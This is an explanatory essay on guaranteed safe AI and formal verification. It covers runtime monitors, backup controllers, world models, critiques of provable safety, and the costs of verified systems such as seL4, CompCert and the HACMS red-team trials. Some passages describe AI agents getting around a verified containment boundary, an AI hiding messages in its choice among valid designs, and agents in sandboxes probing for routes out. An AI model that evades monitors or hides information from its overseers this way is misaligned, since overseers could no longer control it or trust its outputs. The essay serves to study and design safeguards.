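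A runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with the assumptions behind the proof. Suppose that in every model in M, demand changes by at most 3% per minute. If the monitor measures a change of 5%, the guarantee no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and the backup should take over. In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitor to predict when an assumption will fail and act before it does. They also give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions, because if both controllers relied on the same assumptions, one failed assumption could invalidate both guarantees.

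Monitors are much better at detecting broken limits than changes in probability. If the chance of an overload rose from two in a million per step to twenty in a million, overloads would still occur only once every five weeks on average, and the operator might blame the first on bad luck.

Even an imperfect monitor could restore the 1,000-step guarantee. If it caught 90% of model errors and the backup handled 99% of those, about 11% of the errors would remain, and the total risk would fall from 1.2% to about 0.3%. Engineers would need evidence for both the 90% and the 99%.

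They would also have to analyse the parts together, because switching rapidly between two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, but still envisages certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, monitor and backup.

### Translating code and screening DNA

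Two of the applications sketched by Dalrymple and colleagues show how much the hardest part of a guarantee can vary with the task.

When an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, the world model can be short, since it covers only the program's inputs and an attacker's powers. Most of the work is proving that the two programs are equivalent, because they may have very different structures and far too many possible inputs to test. Researchers have managed this in simple cases, including programs that only compute a result and change nothing else. Equivalence is harder to define for large programs, partly because some of their behaviour comes from bugs that nobody wants to keep. Once equivalence is defined, better automated provers should help directly with the proof.

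It should be fairly straightforward to prove that a program for screening DNA orders rejects every order containing any of 10,000 listed sequences. But people want it to reject every sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, including unlisted ones. Proving that it does depends on the biology in the world model. A perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, even with a better prover.

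Tegmark and Omohundro imagine proofs blocking a bioterrorist attack at every stage. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without their own proofs of safety. Proving that a molecule is safe requires a very good model of human biology, and if the model is cautious, the AI might have to reject most new medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the screening system to accept beneficial sequences, which prevents it from simply refusing everything but requires an even better model. The later stages may be much easier to secure than the first, because enforcing a rule that chips run only programs with a valid certificate requires no knowledge of biology.

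### What people still have to trust

The figure δ doesn't include the chance that something outside the proof is wrong. Suppose a proof limits the risk of failure to one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the operator has installed a different version of the software. Unless there is separate evidence that the other version is safe, the proof can't support a limit much below one in 1,000. People have to trust five things:

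- the specification
- the world model
- the hardware
- the proof checker
- the match between the system in the proof and the one in use

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving, so these are what people most need to understand and audit. A system can satisfy a specification for a useless reason. For example, a battery with a disconnected alarm satisfies "Whenever the alarm sounds, charging stops within a second" because the alarm never sounds. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on the actions AI agents can take, acknowledges this gap in its own checks and proposes an extra one to close it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), which verifies a gate for agents' actions, already includes such a check. It proves that the gate refuses when it should, and also confirms that the unsafe configuration is possible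 in the model, so the proof doesn't hold merely because that configuration can never occur.

Software that has been proved correct can still fail because of the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the machines. They cite work on Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits change in the rows next to it. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores in it does not cover this attack. Tegmark and Omohundro want to verify hardware as well, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists chains of verification from the hardware upwards as a research direction. Such chains would require fewer assumptions, but the lowest link would still depend on physics and on the factory having built the device as designed.

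The proof checker is probably the smallest of these concerns, because it is so short that operators can easily run a second, independently written one. Operators also rely on the axioms that the checker accepts.

Ensuring that the proof matches the running system is harder. The main theorem in *Containment Verification* applies to a mathematical model of the agent software, not to the Python program that runs. The theorem also holds only if everything an agent does to the outside world passes through the verified boundary. The guarantee would not cover an agent that found another route, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

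*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* avoids part of this problem by verifying the same function that the finished product calls to decide whether an action may proceed. A tool checked four properties of this function for all possible inputs. One is that if the gate closes after a failure, it stays closed throughout a waiting period. Users still have to trust the compiler that turns the function into machine code. The function is also tiny compared with a neural network.

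A proof about a neural network may assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Dalrymple's plan had a stretch goal of building a tool to turn a verified network into a program that almost certainly computes the same function. Developers could also replace the network with ordinary verified code, but an AI system may be able to write only some of its knowledge as code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares this to a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not how they recognise their own mother.

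A regulator who had no part in the proof also needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in question. Developers could publish a digital fingerprint of the verified software, but the regulator would still have to confirm that the operator's machines are running that software. Some developers will also want to keep their systems secret. Ammann suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but expects that adapting them to systems this large will take more research.

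## Can guarantees cover general-purpose systems in an open world?

The grid battery performs one task, and engineers can list most of what affects it. A general-purpose agent may write to strangers, order chemicals and hire contractors, so its world model would have to cover people, markets and biology as well as machines. Many critics of GS AI accept proofs about software and simple controllers but doubt that anyone can extend them to such agents.

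### The sceptics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) sets out these doubts at length, starting with the lack of examples. A proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be very valuable to its maker, even if nobody worried about advanced AI. Dickson argues that several such proofs would already exist if they were remotely practical, and he says there are none for any engineered system in the physical world.

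The closest existing examples are narrower than a guarantee for a general-purpose system. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the onboard program, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

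The first limitation Dickson identifies is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system can cover only an approximation of it, and probably only for a short time. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily. Engineers verify properties of the cars' onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

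He also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a new virus and the whole body over several years to predict precisely how the virus would affect someone. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer can't tell whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so it isn't clear whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

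Measurement is a further obstacle, because even a perfect model is of little use without data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson expects AI to help find proofs. But he thinks modelling and specification are harder, and that an AI good enough to do them might already be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a milder complaint. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

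### Sound models and exact models

Much of Dickson's case assumes that a guarantee needs exact predictions. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that it needs a sound model, meaning one whose claims are all true, even if it leaves a lot out. For example, a model that shows only that a machine stays below 50 degrees can't predict its temperature at noon, but it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees won't melt. Incomplete data about the starting conditions also matter less, because the model can allow for a range of them.

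Ammann applies this to viruses. She argues that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, which would be infeasible. They could pair each protein the virus produces with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells had 5,000 relevant ones, this would take 100,000 small simulations.

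The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider screening scheme she builds on it is too hard for now. The test covers only part of Dickson's question, since one of his examples is DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, without a virus.

A reader of Dickson's post objects that the GS AI paper proposed only modest checks, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper does propose such checks, but the DNA screening it sketches is also meant to reject anything usable as a pathogen or toxin, which is much closer to the problem Dickson describes.

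Simplified models can be useful. Google DeepMind trained a table tennis robot in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But the approximation had no proven limit on its error, and the consequences of an error in table tennis are minor.

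The harder task is to find a model that is both sound and informative, since we can't prove anything useful with a model in which anything can happen. One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that people can build sound models that avoid this problem, but thinks it is an excellent idea to monitor systems for anomalies.

A self-driving car shows how an overly cautious world model can make a guarantee useless. Suppose the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment at 3 metres per second. Someone walking a metre from the car's path could be in front of it in a third of a second. Even if the car reacted instantly and braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have to stay below about 8 km/h to guarantee that it stopped before then. Engineers can let it drive faster by assuming that people don't step suddenly into traffic, but then the guarantee doesn't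 cover the occasions when someone does.

The problem is worse when the danger lies in how people respond to a system's messages. Ammann wants GS AI to handle systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would build a sound model of that. If the model allows for any possible response to a message, some of those responses will be harmful, and a gatekeeper would have to block every message.

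Ammann partly agrees with the sceptics about the approach's scope. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it is much less suited to problems that depend on individual people, unless their differences average out across a large population. She doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. She hopes instead that the same tools could produce many narrow applications that together would cover a wide range of uses.

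Ammann and her critics therefore disagree less about chatbots than about how much useful work would remain. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work could pass such checks. An estimate of that share would probably be the most useful figure for judging how far the approach can go.

### Does a capable planner prove that the world can be modelled?

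Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex.

The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable, as in the (1 − ε)^n rule. This avoids overstating safety, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong. For an agent with free access to the internet, the calculated upper bound on the chance of serious harm might be 90%.

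Another answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, they argue, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. That may be true if ensuring means near-certainty, but people often get good evidence of safety without much of a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Such experience provides little evidence about very rare disasters, so this answer is more convincing for extreme risks than for everyday ones.

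Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI can be powerful enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably, which would require it to predict the effects of its actions.

This does show that something could predict some parts of the world. But a dangerous agent needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to exclude every relevant harm. Suppose there are 1,000 separate routes to a disaster, and an agent has an independent 1% chance of understanding each one well enough to use it. The agent then has a 99.996% chance of understanding at least one. If the defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of modelling each route correctly, they have only a 37% chance of modelling all of them correctly.

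The agent can also pick plans that tolerate mistakes, and correct those mistakes as it goes. For example, a burglar who can look round the corner doesn't need to predict a guard's movements for the whole night. A verifier, however, has to reach its conclusion before the action takes effect.

The agent's model may also be impossible to audit, because it exists only as billions of numbers inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both readably and very accurately, and they note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A system that could plan around people would show, perhaps too late, that an accurate model is possible, but it would not show that people could audit one.

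Defenders have one advantage that the numerical example leaves out. A gatekeeper can refuse any plan it can't analyse, so it has to model only the actions it allows. A simple rule can also exclude many plans at once. If a machine has no outgoing connection of any kind, nobody needs to model the thousands of plans that would require one. But this works best when the agent has few kinds of action available, and people want general-purpose agents for the many things they can do.

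The argument also does not cover harm that an agent causes through incompetence. A careless agent could delete a hospital's records even if it predicted everything poorly.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics have tried to prove that verification must fail. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) treats an agent as a program that alternates between acting and observing. A rulebook sorts every possible history of actions and observations into good and bad. An agent passes if, after any good history, it always chooses an action that keeps the history good. Jilk's theorem is that no program can correctly determine for every agent whether it passes.

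The proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953. Call a property of what programs compute "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. Jilk then only has to show that some agents pass and others fail. (His condition for a workable rulebook needs a small repair. It lets the right action depend on an observation that the agent hasn't made yet, so there could be a rulebook that no agent can follow, and the question would then have an easy answer.)

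The theorem rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about one particular agent. Jilk acknowledges this, giving the example of an agent that never does anything. Similarly, no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but it's easy to see that a countdown from 100 will. Omohundro made this point in reply to Dickson, arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

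Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so in principle a program could check them all. In practice there are usually too many to check, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Jilk's practical objections are more troubling for proponents. Developers would have to repeat the proof whenever they changed the agent's code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might ever learn from. He therefore considers a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action against the rulebook and replaces any action that breaks the rules. Developers could verify the governor once and keep it while the agent changed. It is essentially a gatekeeper of the kind the GS AI paper described eight years later.

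However, the governor works only if a program can apply the rulebook, and some natural rules make that impossible. If the agent can build other agents, the rulebook should let it build only agents that always follow the rules. To apply this rule to every possible design, the governor would have to solve the problem that Jilk proved unsolvable. Developers might avoid this by requiring every new agent to run behind the same governor, but this would restrict how the new agents could be designed.

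Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, and the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one. Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and the policy it should obey as a single string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". The theorem says that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, there is no proof of a statement of this form:

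P(x) and K(x) > n

Vassilev adapted the following argument from Chaitin. Suppose, for some large number n, a formal system could prove that a string x is complex, meaning that no program of n symbols or fewer prints it. A program could then search for such a proof and print x. The program would have to contain n, but this takes only about log n symbols, so the program would be shorter than n symbols and x would not be complex.

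Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a certain complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that a verifier can't prove both that a case is compliant and that it is complex, but safety only requires proof that it is compliant. Suppose the policy is that a car must drive below 50 km/h, and x contains the chosen speed along with a million random-looking pixels from the camera. A program can read the speed, find that it is 40 km/h and prove compliance, however complex the pixels are. The same is true of any policy that a program can check with a finite calculation, because the record of the calculation serves as the proof.

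Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, which GS AI might also do. This is sensible, but if the conclusion about fixed verifiers were right, some outputs would have no proof that a fixed checker could accept.

Proponents have also overstated what theorems show. Omohundro has argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has can be formally proved. But the theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. A program might never break a rule even though this can't be proved from the axioms. For a finite machine over a fixed number of steps, every true property does have a proof, but it may be far too long for anyone to find.

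### Why "harm" resists specification

Even a perfect world model would only predict outcomes, and someone would still have to define which of them are harmful. Jilk considers a system that recognises humans perfectly and has the rule "never kill a human". It still needs a definition of killing. A list of weapons and poisons can never be complete, and if the system would gain by killing someone, it can look for a method that isn't on the list. Changing the rule to "do not cause a human's death" would instead require a definition of "cause". That definition would have to settle whether a system causes a death when it sends the last ambulance to one patient and another dies.

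Dalrymple and colleagues add that harm is a vague idea, and people disagree about whether anyone was harmed in borderline cases. Any formal definition has to settle those cases or leave them to a neural network that has learned to recognise harm from examples.

The usual solution is a proxy, a simpler rule that is subject to Goodhart's law, so a search for good plans can exploit even an accurate one. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets past the rule. If a system picked plans at random, such harm would be rare. But if it searches a million plans for the cheapest one that the rule accepts, about 100 of them will be harmful plans that get past the rule. Harmful plans are often cheaper because they skip precautions. If the cheapest accepted plan is one of those 100, the system will choose it every time. A more thorough search makes this more likely, even though the rule is as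 accurate as before.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy them completely and gains nothing by optimizing further. This removes one source of pressure, but the pressure in the example comes from the search for plans that use few resources, so it would remain.

Developers could instead try to learn what people want by observing their choices, but the same choices can fit several different sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and watching them take the stairs more often won't show which. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data would leave this ambiguity, and people usually can't read the resulting description of the preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention rules that demand more than safety requires, such as a rule that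 a system should not have any incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule would exclude most jobs that people want agents to do.

AI may make this work easier by looking for situations where two proposed specifications give different answers. People could then decide which answer they prefer.

### Translating requirements into logic

Many requirements, such as "log in before opening any customer record", are easy to state in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into formal logic. The latest evidence on how well this works comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of research on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents based on language models. It covers 38 studies published since 2022, selected from 71 unique records found in a May 2026 search of six databases.

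They identify specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a standard formal language for planning problems. The translations usually followed the language's grammar, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

A grammatical mistake in a formula is usually less dangerous than a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, because software would reject the mistake. For example, a model might translate the rule about customer records as "if the agent opens a customer record, it logs in at some point". An agent that reads the records first and logs in afterwards satisfies this formula, so a verifier could produce a valid proof even though the agent breaks the original rule.

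Even much better translators might not be good enough by themselves. If each rule independently had a 95% chance of being translated correctly, a specification with 20 rules would be entirely correct only about 36% of the time. People would still have to check each formula or test it on examples.

Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. Fifteen of the studies they reviewed use methods that check plans before the agent acts, but most of these methods need a finite workflow laid out in advance. Monitoring agents as they act is more mature, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and agents whose actions are blocked may fail to finish their tasks. Only one study used a probabilistic model, although language models behave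 partly at random.

The survey's figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of their nine main claims lowest for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. One reviewer selected the original studies. When three of the authors checked a repeated search in September, they mostly agreed about which papers to include. But the second search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies and found ten eligible papers that the first had missed. Language models have also improved since many of the studies appeared, so today's models may translate better.

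### Guaranteeing less

Developers can avoid the hardest specifications by choosing properties that are easier to define. For example, they can define safety for a whole vehicle instead of the part that recognises objects, because a collision is a physical event that they don't have to describe in pixels. The proof would still need an upper limit on how often the car's neural network misses people, and that limit would have to come from tests.

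Some useful properties don't involve harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in a certain area, stop after a set time or shut down on a remote command. They also suggest sensors that erase their secret keys if tampered with. These guarantees would limit what an agent could do but wouldn't make it behave well within those limits. A remote off-switch, for example, protects people only if someone notices a problem in time.

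Another option is to guarantee that a system can recover. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller works alongside a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that for at least the next two steps the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If a further step would remove that possibility, the backup takes over. This suits a battery or an aircraft much better than an agent that publishes things, because a backup can't undo what people have already learned, such as how to build a weapon.

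Ammann also considers an AI that hides a message or a dangerous side effect in a solution that passes the checks. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. She would ask for a proof that only one solution is possible. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one solution. A tie-breaking rule such as "choose the cheapest" could create one, but proving that nothing cheaper exists may be much harder than finding a good design. Ammann accepts that developers may have to settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

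Bengio's approach gives up some certainty to apply more widely. It estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm, using a theory of the world that is both plausible and alarming. This requires the probability of each theory given the data, which is usually too hard to calculate exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a large neural network to generate theories at random, with frequencies that roughly match their probabilities. More training should make the match closer, and developers could use samples to estimate the remaining error. They could also favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back, so that people can read them.

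In principle, this could cover situations for which nobody can write a complete set of rules. The main weakness is that the network may overlook a theory. If a theory that predicts disaster has a 1% probability, 1,000 fair samples will almost certainly include it, but more samples won't help if the network hasn't learned to produce that theory. For this reason, Ammann says that more computing makes such an estimate more trustworthy, but no given amount makes it fully trustworthy.

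### The judgement on current frontier systems

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judge that, with current models and methods, quantitative and formal techniques can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, though further work may make them practically useful. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the document in April 2025. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI were involved, with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark on the planning committee and Dalrymple among the contributors.

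The 2026 evidence gives no reason to change this conclusion. Dantas and colleagues found no guarantees for whole tasks, even in research on agents. The verified gates and boundaries described in the previous section are real progress, but they restrict what an agent can do through a particular channel and prove nothing about how the model itself behaves. Song and colleagues had already listed this kind of work, including proofs about containment measures and AI-written code, as a possible use of formal verification.

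They also suggest making the problem smaller. Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control, so developers could leave out one of the three. For example, the protein-folding program AlphaFold is extremely capable in its field but has neither autonomy nor generality. Developers could also provide guarantees for some modules of a larger system, which would leave people with less to control directly.

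The consensus cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. A gatekeeper in front of an enormous neural network may not need to be as complex as the network, because it only has to deal with the variety of actions that can pass through it, not with everything that happens inside the network. A simple gatekeeper may be enough if the network can only send a battery one of ten commands, but if the network can send any email in English, the gatekeeper has to deal with everything that people can say in English.

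## What does formal assurance cost?

Engineers could probably verify a gatekeeper that handles ten battery commands, but they would pay for it in four ways:

- They would have to write the specification and the world model.
- They would have to find a proof.
- They would have to repair the proof whenever the software, the grid or the requirements changed.
- They would lose some performance, because the gatekeeper would refuse some safe commands or because they had chosen a simpler design that was easier to verify.

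The best records of what formal assurance costs come from ordinary software, where the world to be modelled is usually a processor or a programming language. They are a good guide to the cost of finding and maintaining proofs, but not to the cost of modelling people, markets or biology.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers proved that the C code always does what a formal specification requires, so any remaining deviation must come from below the level of C, for example from the hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017),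 in *The HACMS program*, give 480,000 lines, perhaps because they count later additions.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
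| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

Other projects can reuse the general tools, so Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take about eight person-years, including the proof. That is twice a standard estimate for developing seL4 without a proof. They put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code, excluding the later proofs, and cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a less demanding certification level. The comparison is rough, because the team had earlier quoted $10,000 for the same rule, but seL4 is cheaper by either figure.

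The half person-year for specifications excludes most of the work of correcting them. During the first stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to the main specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the second stage of the proof then exposed 144. Some of the money spent on the proof therefore paid for debugging the team would have needed anyway.

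CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes a proof that the instructions preserve the meaning of the source code. The proof covers compilation from Clight, a large subset of C, to assembly code for PowerPC processors. In *Verifying a compiler* (2011), Leroy put the work at 50,000 lines and four person-years, while Fisher and colleagues give 42,000 lines and three person-years. By 2018 the work had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

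Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took less effort than seL4. A compiler is easy to specify, since its output has to behave like its input, but a full specification of a kernel is long. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, which Leroy could prove correct independently, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. A large neural network has neither advantage, so it makes sense to try to verify a gatekeeper first.

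Random testing later showed the limits of CompCert's guarantee. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. After six processor-years of tests, CompCert was the only compiler for which his tool could not find any incorrectly compiled code.

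### Keeping a proof up to date

The effort needed to repair a proof depends less on the size of a change than on how much of the proof relied on the old behaviour. The seL4 team took two or three days to verify small optimisations that took a day to write. A system call that combined existing ones took them a day to add and less than a week of proof changes. But adding a new kind of access right, which the kernel creates on the fly, changed less than 5% of the code and required about a person-year of proof repair, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on.

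A computer rechecks all the seL4 proofs after each change and shows the team which parts need repair. The existing proof also reduces the work needed for some new ones. For example, Klein and colleagues wanted to prove that no program can alter data without permission. They already knew that the C code followed the specification, so they could work with the specification, which is much simpler. The proof took 7.4 person-months, roughly a tenth of what they estimate it would have taken with the C code.

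Formal assurance takes much less time and effort if engineers accept a weaker guarantee. Facebook's Infer tool checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, so programmers can run it on every change they submit. But it proves only that the code is free of two kinds of bug.

AI developers would probably face large changes more often than the seL4 team did. Even a gatekeeper's proof, which can remain valid when the model changes, would need repair if the new model had to take kinds of action the old rules didn't cover.

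### Speed and features given up

Verified software is usually somewhat slower than the alternatives. The figures below come from Fisher and colleagues, who took them from the developers' own papers.

| Verified system | Speed |
|---|---|
| seL4 | 227 processor cycles to send a basic message, against 206 for a similar unverified kernel |
| CompCert | Compiled programs run 12% slower than with the common compiler gcc at its second optimisation level |
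| FSCQ file system | 80% of the speed of an unverified file system |
| Quark web browser | 24% overhead on ten websites |
| SHA-256/HMAC, a cryptographic program | Same as the version in OpenSSL, a widely used library |

Verified programs can end up slower because each optimization needs more proof, though the proof itself doesn't slow the program. Programmers usually gain speed by adding special routines for common cases, and with verified code they stop once the program is fast enough. Klein and colleagues had an unverified version of seL4 that could send a message in 188 cycles, but they kept a slower version, partly because verifying every small improvement wasn't worth the effort.

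Klein and colleagues also gave up a larger improvement, in how quickly seL4 responds to interrupts, which are signals that require an immediate response from the processor. seL4 may take up to 481 microseconds to respond. They think a redesign could reduce this to about 60 microseconds, but it would require many additional proofs, most of them hard. The longer delay rules seL4 out for some uses where timing is critical.

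### Attacks on verified vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $70 million on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that tested whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Fisher and colleagues, who include DARPA staff, report that before the engineers changed anything, a professional red team spent six weeks with the programme's vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team found serious flaws in every vehicle. In one demonstration, it connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took control.

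The engineers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of the new system. It was free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit. It discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. Any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

In the second phase, the quadcopter carried a computer running seL4, which separated the critical software from a compartment containing Linux and an unverified camera program. The engineers gave the red team full control of the Linux compartment on both the quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people. The attackers could not get out of the compartment or disrupt either vehicle. During one quadcopter flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety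 pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

In the last phase, the engineers verified a geofence, a monitor that keeps a vehicle inside a set area. Malware loaded by a dishonest mechanic could not make the helicopter leave that area, and neither could malware that came installed on a camera.

The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and, in the first phase, any attack that required physical access. Jamming was another gap, because a proof about the messages a vehicle receives doesn't help if none arrive. The seL4 proofs also largely leave out timing channels, where one program works out another's secrets from how long operations take.

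The red team's early success makes its later failures more informative, because it had the same amount of time and similar access in each attempt. But the original quadcopter had no security, and even an unverified system that checked who was sending commands would have been harder to hijack, so the improvement can't all be credited to the proofs. The compartment test gives clearer evidence of the proofs' value, because the attackers already had full control on one side of a boundary that the seL4 team had proved secure.

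An AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as those attackers. The HACMS results suggest that engineers can contain it by verifying a small part of the system, as long as every route out passes through that part.

### How AI changes the effort of proving

Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study estimating that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. AI could make this shortage matter less. For his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Yao tested how well language models write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. He used 423 problems with specifications in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. With access to a search of Lean's library of mathematics and a limit of 50 turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the problems.

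Yao also tried two ways of dividing the work. In one, a coordinating model explored different continuations of a partial proof. In the other, it managed several helper models, each with its own record of the work so far. The helpers solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems while generating less text. A single agent did better on the hardest problems, where working without interruption helped.

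These results show that finding proofs now takes much less effort, at least for separate exercises with ready-made specifications. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to work out more than 150 invariants, most of them connected. Yao himself calls for harder benchmarks based on modern code. His supervisor, Tegmark, advocates provable safety, but Lean checked the proofs.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) makes the most ambitious claim about cost. He reports that in five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions, he directed five AI agents that produced a verified compiler, a small operating program and a processor design. Lean checked the proofs, and no person reviewed any of them. Hickey concludes that AI has turned verification from an expense into a requirement for productive work, because nobody could otherwise trust so much machine-written material.

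His own records support a narrower conclusion. Most of the output was mathematics, with more than 320,000 lines of Lean, compared with about 22,000 for the compiler, operating program and related parts. The best-known theorems in the mathematical part were already established, so mathematicians had long agreed on how to state them, whereas someone who verifies new software has to decide for themselves what to prove.

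The processor was also only partly verified. Of the logic cells in the final layout, agents wrote 61.9% without a proof in Lean, and 12.9% came from designs that Lean had checked. Other tools, which Lean did not check, compared the design with the resulting circuit. No physical chip exists yet, and Hickey expects delivery in May 2027.

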